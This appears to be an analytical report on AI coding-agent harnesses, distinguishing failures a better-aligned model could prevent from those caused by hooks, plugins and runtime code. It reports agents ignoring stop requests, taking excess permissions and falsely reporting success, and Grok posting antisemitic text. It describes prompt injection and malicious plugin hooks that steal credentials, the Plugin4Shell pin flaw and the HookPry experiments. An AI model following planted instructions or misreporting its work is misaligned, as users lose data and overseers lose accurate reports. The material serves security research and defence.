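# Agent failures that aligning the model cannot prevent

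## The parts of an AI agent and what the model sees of them

An AI agent is a program that carries out tasks by repeatedly calling a large language model. The model takes in text and produces text. It cannot open a file, start a program or send a message by itself. Other software carries out these actions when they are specified in the model's output, and returns the results to the model as more text. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex CLI work this way on a programmer's own computer, and so does OpenClaw, an agent that people can also reach through chat applications.

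Much of the research on AI safety concerns the model, particularly model-level alignment, which means training the model to act as its developers and users intend. But an agent's behavior also depends on the software around the model, and some harm can arise in that software regardless of how the model was trained. Identifying these cases requires some knowledge of the agent's parts.

Engineers call the software around the model the harness. In *Harness Engineering*, Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues (2026) define an agent as a model plus a harness. They found the same seven subsystems in the source code of eleven coding agents, including the tools, the permission controls, the means of adding extensions and the loop that calls the model. The smallest of these harnesses has about 100 lines of code and a single tool, and the largest reach a million lines. In *What makes a harness a harness*,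 de Macedo (2026) gives a stricter definition, which requires a loop, a tool interface, active management of what the model receives, and at least one control that does not depend on the model's obedience. The runtime is the part of the harness that builds the model's input, reads its replies, runs tools and checks permissions.

### From the request to the model's reply

Suppose a programmer starts a coding agent in a project folder and types "run the tests and fix what fails". The harness is already running as an ordinary process under the programmer's user account, so it has host privileges, the rights to read files and start processes on the computer. According to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, Claude Code can run any command that the user could run.

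The runtime first assembles the context, meaning the text and other data that the model receives at one step. The user's typed request is a small part of it. In the sample session of Anthropic's *Explore the context window*, about 7,850 tokens (words or pieces of words) load before the user types anything: general instructions, notes from earlier sessions, a description of the computer, the names of available tools, and the project's own instruction files. The request then adds 45 tokens. Most of the material loaded before the request never appears on the user's screen.

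Codex also puts a description of its sandbox into the context. A sandbox is a set of limits, imposed through the operating system, on the files and network connections a command can reach. The description covers which folders are writable and when the model should ask for approval, but other code enforces the limits. These limits apply only to Codex's own shell tool. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains that tools from outside servers have to supply their own safeguards.

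The runtime then sends the context over the network to a service that runs the model. The service's address is a setting, and Codex works with any service that implements the same interface, so a user can add a relay that passes messages between the agent and the model provider. Research papers often call this relay an API router. It needs no privileges on the programmer's computer, yet everything the agent and the model exchange goes through it. The model provider's server arranges the material into the final prompt, and Bolin notes that a different implementation could arrange it differently. The model receives only the finished prompt, with no reliable record of how it was produced.

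The model has no privileges on the host computer. It produces either a message for the user or a tool call, which is structured text that names a tool and its arguments. Here the call names the shell and the command that starts the tests, and nothing in the project has changed yet.

### From the reply to a change on the computer

The runtime now has to turn that text into an action. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) divides this work among several components. A parser reads the reply, a dispatcher selects the tool and passes on its arguments, and a permission gate decides whether the call may proceed. Other components build prompts, load add-ons, write to memory and handle network traffic. All of them run with the same host privileges, so no internal boundary stops a fault in one from affecting the others.

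In Claude Code the permission gate consults rules that deny, ask about or allow particular commands, in that order, and the first match settles the matter. Where no rule applies, the outcome depends on the permission mode. In manual mode the harness asks the user before it edits a file or runs a shell command. In auto mode, which recent versions start in by default, a second model reviews most actions and blocks those it classifies as risky. (Security engineers call a component that checks every protected action against a policy a reference monitor, a standard that a given permission gate may or may not meet.)

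If the call passes, the shell starts the tests. The test process also has the user's rights, unless a sandbox narrows them. The model may have asked for "npm test", a standard command in JavaScript projects, but the project's configuration determines which program that command starts. The runtime appends the program's output to the context and calls the model again. In Anthropic's sample session, which concerns a login bug, the model receives about 1,200 tokens of output, while the user sees little more than the number of tests that passed. The model then asks to read some source files, edit one, and run the tests again, and each request goes through the same steps.

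The edit can trigger an action that the model did not request. A hook is a setting that makes the harness run a fixed command when a given event occurs, and a common one reformats a file after every edit. *On the Maintenance and Co-evolution of Agent Plugins* (2026) explains that programmers use hooks so that such steps happen every time, without relying on the model to decide whether to act. Command hooks run with the user's full permissions. Whether the model learns of the formatting hook depends on how the hook's author wrote it. Text that the hook returns in a designated field enters the context, but its plain output goes to a debug log that the model never receives. Claude Code does add a note to the context when a file that the model has read changes on disk, so the model may see that the file changed without seeing that a hook changed it.

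A hook that fires before a tool call can block the call or rewrite its arguments. One that fires afterwards can replace the result that the model receives, although, as Anthropic points out, the tool has already run by then and its effects stand. Two of the five kinds of hook in Claude Code consult a model, but in a separate call with its own prompt. *A Blind Trust, the Bloody Thrust* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between producing an event and handling it. The model may influence whether an edit happens, but once it has happened, the harness looks up the hook and starts the command through its own control path.

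Many hooks come as part of an extension, which is an add-on that the user loads into the harness. A plugin is an extension that can bundle hooks with written instructions for the model, helper agents and tool servers. A tool server is a separate program that provides tools to the agent, often over the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for such connections. Some tool servers are remote, and the harness starts others on the user's computer. The agent would probably use a tool server to look up a failing test in the team's issue tracker. The model would receive the tool's name, its description and the result it returned, but not the server's code.

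The run normally ends when the model produces a message without a tool call, such as a report that all tests pass. The harness can also end it earlier by limiting steps or cost. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026) make the harness, not the model, responsible for which actions are available, who may invoke them and when execution stops. In a long session, the harness may also replace the conversation with a summary, and the model works from that summary from then on. The summary is about an eighth as long as the conversation in Anthropic's sample, and it can omit instructions from early in the session.

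A scheduler decides when agent runs, scripts and retries start, so they can begin with nobody at the keyboard. If the programmer wants the same test run every morning, the scheduler supplies the request. According to OpenClaw's *Cron jobs (Gateway scheduler)*, its scheduler runs in the gateway, the long-running program that connects the agent to chat services, and "not inside the model". A scheduled job there can be an agent turn, which calls the model, or a plain shell command on the host, which does not. Unlike the session at the terminal, scheduled runs in Anthropic's cloud have no approval prompts while they are under way.

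### What alignment training changes

A language model assigns a probability P(*y* | *c*) to each possible output *y* given a context *c*. Alignment training adjusts the model's parameters to shift these probabilities. For example, when the context asks the model to destroy a colleague's files, training makes a refusal more likely and a deletion command less likely.

The rest of the agent can be written as two functions. One of them, B, builds the context from the current state *s*, which includes the conversation so far and the contents of the computer. The other, E, carries out the output and leaves a new state *s′*. A single step is then:

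*c* = B(*s*)
*y* drawn from P(*y* | *c*)
*s′* = E(*s*, *y*)

B and E are mostly ordinary code, written by the harness's developers and by whoever wrote the extensions that the user installed. A better-aligned model changes the second line but not the code behind the other two. Some changes of state, such as those made by a scheduled shell command, don't involve the second line at all. A failure can therefore result from a harmful choice by the model, from a proper action that happens to set off other code, or from code that runs without any action by the model.

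In practice the separation is slightly less strict. Codex ships with different instructions for different models, so changing the model also changes some of the text in *c*. A well-trained model can also make good use of what it receives, for instance by warning the user when a tool result makes no sense. It can request edits to the harness's settings too, if its permissions allow. But these warnings and requests are outputs, which have an effect only if E carries them out or passes them on.

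Zhang and colleagues describe the case where that last condition fails. A model's refusal of a dangerous request does not help if the parser strips it out, and a harmless add-on does not help if the loader runs its setup hook before the permission gate. Each component may be correct by itself while the agent as a whole is unsafe. In the notation above, the harm would still occur in E even if the refusal had a probability of one.

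### Not seeing an event, and seeing it too late

This structure limits the model in two separate ways. The first is that an event may leave no trace in the context, as when the formatting hook writes only to a log or a relay alters a message on its way. If a harmful state *s*₁ and a harmless state *s*₂ produce exactly the same context, so that B(*s*₁) = B(*s*₂), the model's output probabilities are the same in both, and training cannot make it respond to one and not to the other. Training could make it suspicious in both cases, but it would then refuse a good deal of legitimate work.

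The other limit is that the model may receive a full and accurate report of an event only when it is too late to stop it. In Claude Code, a hook that runs after an edit can pass an error message to the model but cannot block the edit, which has already happened. The model can propose a repair at its next step, and Claude Code keeps snapshots of files from before the model edits them. However, the snapshots do not cover databases and other remote systems, and restoring files does not make a leaked password secret again.

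Putting more of the harness's activity into the context addresses the first limit, because the model can then respond to that activity. It does little for the second, which requires a check before the action.

### Prompt injection

The best-known attack on agents, prompt injection, does pass through the model. Someone plants text in what the model reads in order to change what the model does. For example, a comment in one of the failing test files might contain an instruction for coding agents to send the project's settings to an outside address. The runtime reads the file at the model's request and adds its contents, including the comment, to the context. The model may then treat the comment as just part of the file, or it may follow the instruction and request the upload.

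The harm depends on that second response, so training that makes it less likely reduces the risk directly. For this reason, Zhang and colleagues group prompt injection with the concerns about the model, although they also count it as a runtime fault when a prompt builder presents outside text as though it were a trusted instruction. Harnesses add further defences. Anthropic lists the permission system as one of Claude Code's defences, and auto mode adds a scan of tool results for suspicious content and the classifier that reviews actions.

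A prompt injection succeeds only if the model produces a harmful output, and the model may decline. But as Li and colleagues observe, the harness can run a command in a hook without the model interpreting, generating or selecting it. A model that refuses every harmful request therefore does not prevent the command from running.

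## How to tell whether a better-aligned model would have prevented a failure

When an agent leaks a password or deletes the wrong folder, an investigator can't tell from the damage alone whether a better-aligned model would have prevented it. The model may have requested the deletion, or a hook may have deleted the folder while the model was doing something harmless. To find out, the investigator can ask what would have happened with a different model in the same harness.

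This test is original to this report. It builds on Li and colleagues' distinction between producing an event and handling it.

### The counterfactual test

The test is to replace the model with every other model that would still do the task and check whether the probability of the failure changes. The replacements include models that nobody has built, because the question is what any training could achieve. The harness stays the same, including its settings and extensions, and so do the user's task and anything an attacker has planted. A fair comparison would also give every model the same instructions.

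P(F | π, H) is the probability that failure F occurs when model π runs in harness H.

A failure F is model-independent if, for a given harness H, P(F | π, H) is the same for every model π that does the task. For example, a hook might copy the user's passwords when a session starts, before the harness has called the model.

A failure is model-triggered if a proper action by the model sets it off and other code then determines the harm. For example, a programmer asks for a bug fix, the model edits a file, and the edit triggers a malicious hook. The probability of this failure can vary by model because some models edit files more often than others, but none of them has chosen a harmful step.

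A failure is model-decided if it can't happen unless the model chooses a harmful step. Failures caused by prompt injection are model-decided, as are many that involve no attacker. *AgentDoG2* (2026), from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, lists agents that ignore requests to stop, that acquire more permissions than they need after a temporary error, and that report success when an action has failed. In the same position, another model could have stopped, asked for permission or reported the failure.

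Software can contribute to a failure that a better-aligned model could have prevented. According to *AgentDoG2*, agents may accept an unverified claim as a valid approval after a summary omits the claim's source. The harness lost the source, but a more cautious model could still have asked the user to confirm the approval.

### Working the test with numbers

Many failures begin with an identifiable event E, such as the start of a session or a tool call. If the harm cannot occur without E, the rules of probability give:

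P(F | π, H) = P(E | π, H) × P(harm | E, π, H)

Where the harness handles the event by itself, the model has no influence on the second factor, and the formula becomes:

P(failure) = P(event given the model) × P(harm given the event, the harness)

The following numbers are invented. One malicious hook runs at the start of every session, and another runs when the model uses a tool. Model A uses a tool in 90% of sessions and model B in 60%. Each hook does damage in 80% of the sessions in which it runs. In the other 20% it fails, perhaps because a firewall blocks it.

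| Hook runs at | P(event), A | P(event), B | P(harm given event) | P(failure), A | P(failure), B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Session start | 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Tool use | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.72 | 0.48 |

The session-start failure is model-independent. The tool-use failure is model-triggered, and it is less likely with model B. This isn't evidence that B is better aligned, because B may answer more questions without looking anything up. On a task that requires a tool, such as repairing a failing test, both models would be certain to use one, and the difference would disappear.

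Prompt injection gives a different pattern. Suppose both models read a planted comment in 90% of sessions, and 80% of the uploads they request succeed. If model A follows the comment in 30% of the sessions where it reads it, the probability of failure is 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.216. If model B follows it in 1% of those sessions, the probability is 0.0072. Training has made the failure thirty times less likely without changing how often the model reads files.

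One plugin can combine these paths. Suppose it steals a password through a session-start hook with probability 0.8, and independently plants instructions that succeed with probability 0.3 for model A and 0.01 for model B. The chance of a theft by at least one path is 1 − (0.2 × 0.7) = 0.86 with A and 1 − (0.2 × 0.99) = 0.802 with B. With a model that never followed the instructions, the chance would still be 0.8. An investigator should apply the test to each path separately, because a single label for the whole plugin would hide the risk from the hook, which is the same for every model.

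Li and colleagues ran a comparison of this kind. The standard deviation of hook attacks' success rates across models ranged from zero to 9.6 percentage points, depending on the harness. They attribute the larger differences to how the models use tools, and call the complete attack "conditionally model-dependent". Their comparison of five models can show that the choice of model matters, but it can't rule out that another model capable of the task would have made a difference. Ruling that out takes an argument from the code, for example that the harness starts the command before it first calls the model.

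### Models that do less, and models that check first

The restriction to models that do the task is there for a reason. A model that refused every request would make no tool calls, so it would never set off the tool-use hook. It would also be useless. (The session-start hook would run anyway.)

Milder versions of the same trade-off have the same problem. To cut its failure probability from 0.72 to 0.1, model A would have to use tools in only 12.5% of sessions, which would leave most of a programmer's work undone. The true reduction in risk might be even smaller, because the table treats each session as a single trial. If the hook ran on every tool call, with an independent 0.8 chance of harm each time, three calls would raise the probability of harm to 0.992. That figure is probably too high, because the calls are unlikely to be independent: a firewall that blocks the first attempt will probably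 block the others.

A more interesting possibility is a model that checks the harness before it starts work. It could read the settings, find an unfamiliar command attached to a hook, and warn the user. Such a model would still do the task, only a little later, so the test has to count it. Whether the warning comes in time depends on the hook:

- If the hook runs on file edits, reading the settings does not set it off, and the user could disable it before the first edit.
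- If it runs on every tool call, reading the settings is itself a tool call, so the inspection can cause the harm it was meant to prevent.
- If it runs at session start, it has already finished.

Model-independent failures are therefore the only ones that no model could have prevented. Training a model to refuse harmful steps does not prevent a model-triggered failure when every step the model takes is proper. To prevent one, the model would have to audit its own harness, have permission to read the relevant files, and recognize a malicious command that may look like ordinary maintenance. Nothing rules out such a model, but refusal training alone would not produce it.

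### Detection is not prevention

If the model finds traces of the session-start hook's theft an hour later and reports them, the probability of a leak in that session is still 0.8. But the report can reduce the number of later leaks. Suppose the model notices half of all leaks, and the user removes the plugin as soon as the model reports one. Ten sessions would then have about two leaks on average, compared with eight if nobody noticed any. The first leak is still as likely as before, and one leak of a password may be enough to do the damage. A description of a failure should therefore include when it happened, because an observant model might have prevented a leak in the ninth session, but no model could have prevented one in the first.

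Detection is less reliable when a malicious hook alters the tool output that the model reads, one of the attack objectives Li and colleagues tested.

### Grok in July 2025

The test is harder to apply when a company blames its software for text that the model wrote. Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, replies publicly on the social network X when users tag it. On July 8, 2025, it praised Hitler, made antisemitic remarks about people with Jewish surnames, and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI's apology that Saturday, as quoted in NewsNation's *Grok issues apology after antisemitic posts controversy*, blamed an update to code upstream of the bot and described the cause as "independent of the underlying language model that powers @grok".

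Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) gives a fuller account of xAI's explanation. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7, the update added outdated instructions to Grok's input, where they stayed for 16 hours. After experimenting with the instructions, xAI identified three lines as responsible. These lines told Grok not to be afraid of offending politically correct people, to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and to reply in an engaging way, as a human would.

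The agent's software built a faulty context, the model wrote the posts, and the software published them. xAI's statement plausibly describes where the change occurred. 80,000 Hours' *MechaHitler* explains that changing a chatbot's instructions doesn't change the model's internals. But the test is whether every useful model would have written those posts under those instructions.

xAI's own explanation suggests otherwise. It said the instructions led Grok to follow earlier posts in a thread instead of "refusing to respond" to unsavory requests, which treats refusal as something the model could have done. Grok did in fact refuse at times that day. 80,000 Hours reports that it praised Hitler when users baited it and then called him a genocidal monster when they followed up. It also declined at first to join a thread about sexually assaulting a political commentator, until users presented the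 request as hypothetical. The harmful replies were therefore not certain under the faulty instructions, and training can change how likely such replies are.

CNN's Hadas Gold ran the closest thing to a comparison between models, reported in Mediaite's *CNN Correspondent Directs Grok AI to Adopt ‘White Nationalist Tone’ During Experiment*. After the incident, she asked Google's Gemini, OpenAI's ChatGPT and Grok to adopt a white nationalist tone and say whether people should be careful around Jews. Gemini and ChatGPT refused, while Grok produced antisemitic conspiracy claims. She repeated the test over several days, and by the Sunday Grok no longer answered the same way. The test did not hold the harness fixed, because each product has its own instructions and perhaps its own filters. Her request was also more explicit than the three lines xAI identified. Even so, the results make it likely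 that a more resistant model would have refused at least some of the July 8 requests.

A later comparison is less direct evidence. The Anti-Defamation League, which campaigns against antisemitism, tested six models between August and October 2025 on how well they detect antisemitism and other extremism. Anthropic's Claude scored 80 and Grok 21, according to The Algemeiner's *ADL Ranks Grok as the Worst AI Chatbot at Detecting Antisemitism* (2026). But a model could be good at detecting extremism and still imitate extremists when instructed to.

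Before xAI published its explanation, the New York University researcher Solomon Messing argued in Engadget's *How exactly did Grok go full 'MechaHitler?'* that a change in training was a more likely cause of Grok's behavior than a system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a chatbot. He was discussing a different line of Grok's instructions, and xAI's later account is evidence against his guess about the trigger. His proposed remedy, which does not depend on that guess, is to build resistance to hateful output during post-training, the stage of training that shapes how a model responds to requests.

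In a July 12 post reproduced in Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler* (2025), Musk wrote that he had spent hours on the system prompt but that too much "garbage" was coming in "at the foundation model level". He was describing the general difficulty of steering Grok between political extremes, so the post does not directly contradict xAI's account of the update, but it suggests that the instructions were only part of the problem.

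On this evidence, the incident was a model-decided failure triggered by a fault in the harness. It is uncertain how much a better-aligned model would have helped. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* points out that xAI publishes Grok's system prompts but little about its training data or alignment methods. 80,000 Hours notes that the manipulation techniques users tried on Grok also work on models with much more safety training. A more resistant model that failed on one provocation in a thousand would still produce about ten such posts in response to ten thousand provocations.

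### Why an outside fix does not settle the question

xAI's experiments changed the instructions and, as far as its account goes, kept the model the same. They are good evidence that the posts depended on the instructions. They could not show that the posts did not depend on the model, because a failure can require two conditions at once, and removing either one then prevents it. The missing experiment would give the outdated instructions and the same X threads to several models, many times each, and compare how often they produced such posts.

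Several controls outside the model could have stopped the incident. A reviewer could have caught the outdated instructions before the update went live. Messing suggested using a separate model to detect and censor hate speech. Gold reports in *xAI issues lengthy apology for violent and antisemitic Grok social media posts* that xAI eventually froze Grok's account on X, although users could still talk to the bot privately. Freezing the account stopped the public posts regardless of what the model would have written next.

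Whether a better-aligned model would have prevented a failure depends on what happens when the model π changes and the harness H stays the same. Finding a control in the harness that would have stopped the failure doesn't show that the model couldn't have prevented it, because adding that control changes H rather than π.

Blocking the network connection, for example, would stop a password leak whether the model requested the upload or a session-start hook sent the password out. A model that ignored planted instructions would prevent the leak only in the first case.

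## Plugins and hooks that run commands without asking the model

A malicious hook uses the same mechanism as a useful one. The difference lies in who wrote the command and whether anyone approved it.

### How a hook starts a command

Anthropic's *Hooks reference* includes an example hook that stops Claude Code from deleting whole folders. Its entry in the settings file specifies an event (a tool call is about to run), a filter (the tool is the shell and the command is "rm", which deletes files) and a short script. When the model requests a deletion, the harness starts the script as a new process and passes it a description of the call. If the call includes the options that delete a folder and everything in it, the script returns a denial, and the harness blocks the call and gives the model the reason.

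The script can be unrelated to the event that starts it. An entry without a filter runs every time the event occurs. Claude Code has more than 30 kinds of event; some occur once a session, some once a turn and some at every tool call. A few can occur without any action by the model, for example when another program changes a file the harness is watching.

The new process has the user's rights. GitHub's Copilot CLI, another coding agent, also runs hooks on the developer's own machine. According to GitHub's *hooks reference*, the CLI loads hooks from organization policy, the user's settings, the project and any plugins, and if several sources have a hook for the same event, it runs all of them. A plugin's hook can therefore run without replacing one of the user's own.

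### Project files that carry commands

Claude Code lets a project folder contain its own settings, including hooks, so that everyone on a team shares them. Anyone who can change the project's files can therefore add a command that runs on other people's computers.

In *Caught in the Hook*, Donenfeld and Vanunu (2026), of the security company Check Point, tested what protected users from such a command. They set up a project with a session-start hook that opened the computer's calculator. When they started Claude Code there, it displayed a prompt to confirm that they trusted the folder, with a note that it might execute files "with your permission". They accepted, and the calculator opened without another prompt. Claude Code required separate approval for shell commands requested by the model but not for the hook's command, even though a stranger might have written the file containing it.

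Two related flaws let project settings take effect before the user answered the question about trust. In the first, the settings could mark a tool server as already approved, so its start command ran. In the second, a setting could redirect the agent's network traffic, which sent the user's API key (the credential that identifies a customer to the model provider) to an outside address. In both cases, the user's only decision was to start the program in that folder, and the model made no decision.

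Anthropic fixed the three flaws between August and December 2025. Tool servers now wait for approval, and the harness makes no requests to the model provider until the user has accepted the folder. For hooks, Anthropic made the warning more explicit, but one answer to it still covered every command in the project.

Related flaws have appeared elsewhere in Claude Code. Adversa AI's *TrustFall* describes a regression in the trust dialog that let a copied project run code outside the sandbox after a single keypress. On automated servers that build and test software, no keypress was needed. An advisory in GitLab's database describes another flaw, which let malicious code inside the sandbox create a file containing hooks that would run with host privileges when Claude Code next started. Anthropic has fixed that flaw too.

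### Updates to a plugin that the user already trusts

Users usually get plugins from a marketplace, a catalog that lists where the harness can download each one. They decide whether to trust a plugin when they install it. That decision applies to every later release under the same name, even though each release can change the plugin's files.

Li and colleagues demonstrated the consequence in Claude Code with their own test plugin. When an update added three hooks, Claude Code loaded them automatically. It didn't notify the user, ask about the individual hooks or ask again whether to trust the plugin. In their scenario, the attacker needs to control only the plugin's description and hook settings. The attacker has no access to the victim's computer, can't plant text in the model's context and doesn't exploit a programming error.

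Codex has a check that this scenario lacks. According to OpenAI's documentation, the user must review the exact definition of any hook, including one that comes with a plugin, before it can run. Codex stores a hash (a short fingerprint computed from the contents) of the approved definition. If an update changes the definition, the hash no longer matches, and Codex skips the hook until the user reviews it again. Vaughan (2026), in *Codex CLI Hooks After GA*, dates the general release of Codex hooks to May 14, 2026, and says hash-based trust was added in the releases that followed.

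Datadog Security Labs found that this review covers the hook's definition but not the contents of any file the definition refers to. If the approved definition runs a script, a later change to the script would presumably not change the hash. Datadog also found that tool servers in a trusted project start before the user's first prompt, without a second review.

### Plugin4Shell and the unverified pin

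Pinning a plugin is another protection against harmful updates. The marketplace records the 40-character identifier of a reviewed version, and the agent is supposed to install only that version. On September 17, 2026, AIR's *Plugin4Shell* described a flaw that defeated this protection in Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Google's Gemini CLI. AIR sells a marketplace and a filter for agent add-ons, so it has a commercial interest in the subject.

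The agents requested the pinned version but never checked that they had received it. Someone who controlled the plugin's code repository could make the request return different code, and the agent would still report that it had installed the reviewed version. That person might be a dishonest author, a new owner or a thief with the author's password. The attack needed no click from the user or request from the model.

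Constantin (2026) says in *Plugin4Shell* that the repair takes one line of code, which compares the version on disk with the pin after the download and stops if they differ. The check has to be in the agent because, as AIR points out, the agent interprets the pin, so even a marketplace that has reviewed its plugins carefully can't fully restore the guarantee.

Digital Matters' *Plugin4Shell* (2026) compared AIR's account with the vendors' own pages on September 27:

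| Agent | First fixed version | What the vendor's pages show |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 2.1.179, released June 16 | Release notes do not mention the fix |
| Codex | 0.146.0 | Changelog includes a change to verify plugin versions |
| GitHub Copilot | None reported | No changelog entry about such a check |
| Gemini CLI | None planned | Google moved consumer users to another product in June |

Digital Matters found no security advisory from any of the four companies, and the press reports it consulted mentioned none. The evidence for Anthropic's fix is AIR's statement that Anthropic confirmed it on June 17. OpenAI's fix is better documented, because OpenAI's changelog describes it and AIR verified it in August. GitHub's documentation described pinned installs as immune to this kind of substitution, so a careful administrator had good reason to rely on them.

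Check Point's February report had already described malicious settings spreading through shared projects, so AIR's claim that Plugin4Shell is the first supply-chain vulnerability of the agent ecosystem is hard to accept. But Plugin4Shell did affect more careful users, those who had chosen a reviewed version and asked for no changes.

### The HookPry experiments

These incidents show that a hook can reach a computer without specific approval. In a September 2026 study, Li and colleagues measured what happens next by running 40 attack cases with a test framework called HookPry. The attacks had ten kinds of objective, including collecting passwords, altering source code and using the victim's computing power.

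They tried each case on 25 combinations of seven harnesses and five model backends, for a total of 1,000 runs. The backends were GitHub Copilot, GLM-4.7-Flash, Kimi-K2.6, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6. In each run the harness started in an environment with artificial files and credentials, loaded the hook and received a request meant to trigger it. A separate program then checked whether the intended effect had occurred, since starting a process was not enough to count as a success.

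The hooks achieved their full effect in 770 runs, achieved part of it in 34, and failed in the other 196. The study classed no runs as "blocked", a category it reserves for runs in which the harness explicitly intercepted the attack. The paper's introduction attributes the absence of blocked runs to the model, but by the study's own definition, it shows only that the harness never explicitly intercepted an attack. It is not evidence that the models were careless, because nobody had asked them to approve the commands.

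The results differed widely between harnesses. The run counts in this table are calculated from the study's percentages, and the spread is the standard deviation of success rates across models.

| Harness | Runs | Full successes | Success rate | Spread across models, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hermes | 120 | 111 | 92.5% | 7.1 |
| WorkBuddy | 120 | 109 | 90.8% | 9.4 |
| OpenCode | 160 | 145 | 90.6% | 4.5 |
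| OpenClaw | 160 | 131 | 81.9% | 1.1 |
| OpenHarness | 120 | 86 | 71.7% | 9.6 |
| Codex CLI | 160 | 104 | 65.0% | 0 |
| Claude Code | 160 | 84 | 52.5% | 2.5 |

Success also depended on the kind of attack. Hooks that needed only the ordinary rights of a local process succeeded most often. Averaged over harnesses, attempts to gain further privileges succeeded 93.5% of the time, compared with 41.7% for attempts to set up remote control of the computer and 55.3% for attempts to survive a restart or cleanup. The latter two kinds of attack never succeeded in Codex CLI. Li and colleagues attribute the lower rates to network rules, file restrictions and isolation, so "none blocked" does not mean that the harness and its surroundings offered no resistance.

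The study's 77% figure assumes that the user has installed the plugin and accepted the update, so it doesn't measure the chance that a malicious update compromises a given user. AIR's earlier work suggests that this assumption is plausible. The company says that a malicious skill it built gave it control of more than 26,000 agents, and it counts 925 skills in use that someone could hijack by taking over their repositories. These figures are the company's own and concern skills rather than plugin hooks.

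Li and colleagues don't say which version of Codex CLI they tested or how their hooks got past the review that OpenAI describes. If they approved the hooks in advance, the 65% result for Codex CLI measures what an approved hook can do and is little evidence of whether a user would have approved it.

They also report that the attack's success rate falls from 92% to zero when new hooks can't inherit the approval given to the plugin. They defined a variant in which the unapproved hook doesn't load, and so can't do anything, but didn't test users with approval prompts. This confirms that the attack depends on inherited approval, but a user who approves every prompt without reading it would still let the hook load.

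### How much the choice of model mattered

The strongest evidence that the model hardly matters comes from Codex CLI, OpenClaw and Claude Code. In Codex CLI, each of the four models tested fully succeeded in 26 of 40 runs. OpenClaw's spread of 1.1 points amounts to a single run. If the runs had been independent, each with a 65% chance of success, sets of 40 would typically have differed from the average by seven or eight points. The identical totals suggest that the case and the harness almost completely determined the outcome, and that the model and luck had little effect.

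The other four harnesses had standard deviations of 4.5 to 9.6 points, which can make differences between models look smaller than they are. In OpenHarness, the attack succeeded in 85% of runs with Kimi-K2.6 and 62.5% with GitHub Copilot, a gap of nine cases out of 40. Some of this gap could be chance, since each model had only 40 runs. The rest fits Li and colleagues' explanation that models differ in how they use tools.

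As a rough estimate from the study's totals, hooks fired in about 82% of all runs. A hook can't do damage without firing, so roughly 94% of those that fired had their full effect (0.77 ÷ 0.82). Of the 230 runs that fell short of full success, about 180 failed because no hook fired and about 50 because something went wrong afterwards.

The chance of harm after the event still depends on the harness. In OpenCode, about 98% of the hooks that fired had their full effect, while in Claude Code the share was at most about 73%. These ratios are approximate because the study's measures aren't fully consistent. For example, resource hijacking in Claude Code succeeded in every run, although the study reports that only 87.5% of the steps leading to it had started.

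Li and colleagues' claim that the model has no influence after the event rests mainly on how the harnesses work, and the nearly constant results in three of them agree with it. They report success rates by model and a combined measure of how many stages of the mechanism started, but they don't report the share of fired hooks that succeeded for each model, which they would need to show the claim directly.

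### A skill is text that the model can refuse

Plugins can also contain skills, which are written instructions, sometimes with scripts, that the model reads when a task calls for them. A malicious skill might tell the model to upload the project's settings as part of a routine check. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a survey of attacks on agents, divides an attack into six stages. One is interpretation, in which the agent may take the planted text as an instruction or as evidence. This happens before any commands run, so the model can stop the attack by recognizing the instruction as harmful. A command in a hook goes from loading to execution without the model interpreting it.

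A comparison by Li and colleagues comes close to isolating this difference. They took 50 targets from MCPTox, a collection of malicious tool descriptions, and built two hooks for each. One hook carried out the harmful action directly, while the other only added the malicious text to the context, so the model had to call a tool for the harm to occur. All the runs used Claude Code with DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

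The direct hooks succeeded in 46 of 50 cases and the text-only hooks in 28 of 50. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to the model's role in the text-only cases, but that explains only part of it. In 12 of the 22 text-only failures, the hook never fired, so its text never reached the model. The hook fired in the other 38 cases and 28 of those ended in harm, so the model can account for at most ten failures. The study doesn't establish whether the model refused, overlooked the instruction or tried and failed in those ten.

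Their statistical test also overstates the certainty because it treats the direct hooks' 92% success rate as a known constant, when it is an estimate from 50 runs. But even in a more cautious calculation, which assumes the results were paired in the least favorable way, chance would produce a gap this large less than once in a thousand times.

For alignment research the 28 successes are as informative as the gap. In each of them the model called the harmful tool after reading text that it could have rejected, so better training might have prevented all 28. The same training would have left the 46 direct attacks almost untouched. (The direct hooks' 92% is also far above the 52.5% that Claude Code had in the main experiment. The cases were different, which is a reason not to treat either figure as a general rate for the product.)

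One package can contain both text for the model to read and commands that run without asking it. In Claude Code, a skill file can define its own hooks, which stay active for the rest of the session once the skill is in use. A model that reads such a skill but ignores its harmful instructions has still activated the hooks.

### What file scanners caught

Even if the model never reads a plugin's command, a scanner could examine the plugin's files before the harness loads them. Li and colleagues tested this with 40 malicious plugins and 40 harmless ones matched to them by type and event. Microsoft Defender, a general antivirus program, detected none of the malicious plugins. Semgrep, a tool that searches code for suspicious patterns, caught 19 with five general rules. HookPolicy, a set of eight rules the researchers wrote for hooks, caught 20.

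Together the three caught 21 plugins and missed 19. Semgrep and HookPolicy found mostly the same plugins, so adding Semgrep to HookPolicy caught only one more. This overlap suggests that another scanner of the same kind would catch few of the rest. A command that reads a settings file or contacts a server can be legitimate in one plugin and theft in another, and it may not be possible to tell which from the files.

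None of the scanners flagged any of the 40 harmless plugins, but these were artificial and simple, and with so few of them the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 8.8%. Real plugins that deploy software or manage passwords would be a harder test. The study did not include commercial scanners designed for agents, or tools that run a plugin and observe its behavior, so it doesn't show how much the best available tools would catch.

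### A hook that changes the model's evidence

A hook can also cause harm by giving the model false information, without giving it any instructions. In one of Li and colleagues' case studies, a user asks for a security check of source code, and the model correctly calls an inspection tool. The tool finds passwords written into the code and a way for outsiders to run commands. Before the result reaches the model, a hook from the same plugin replaces it with a report of zero vulnerabilities. The model then tells the user that the code is safe.

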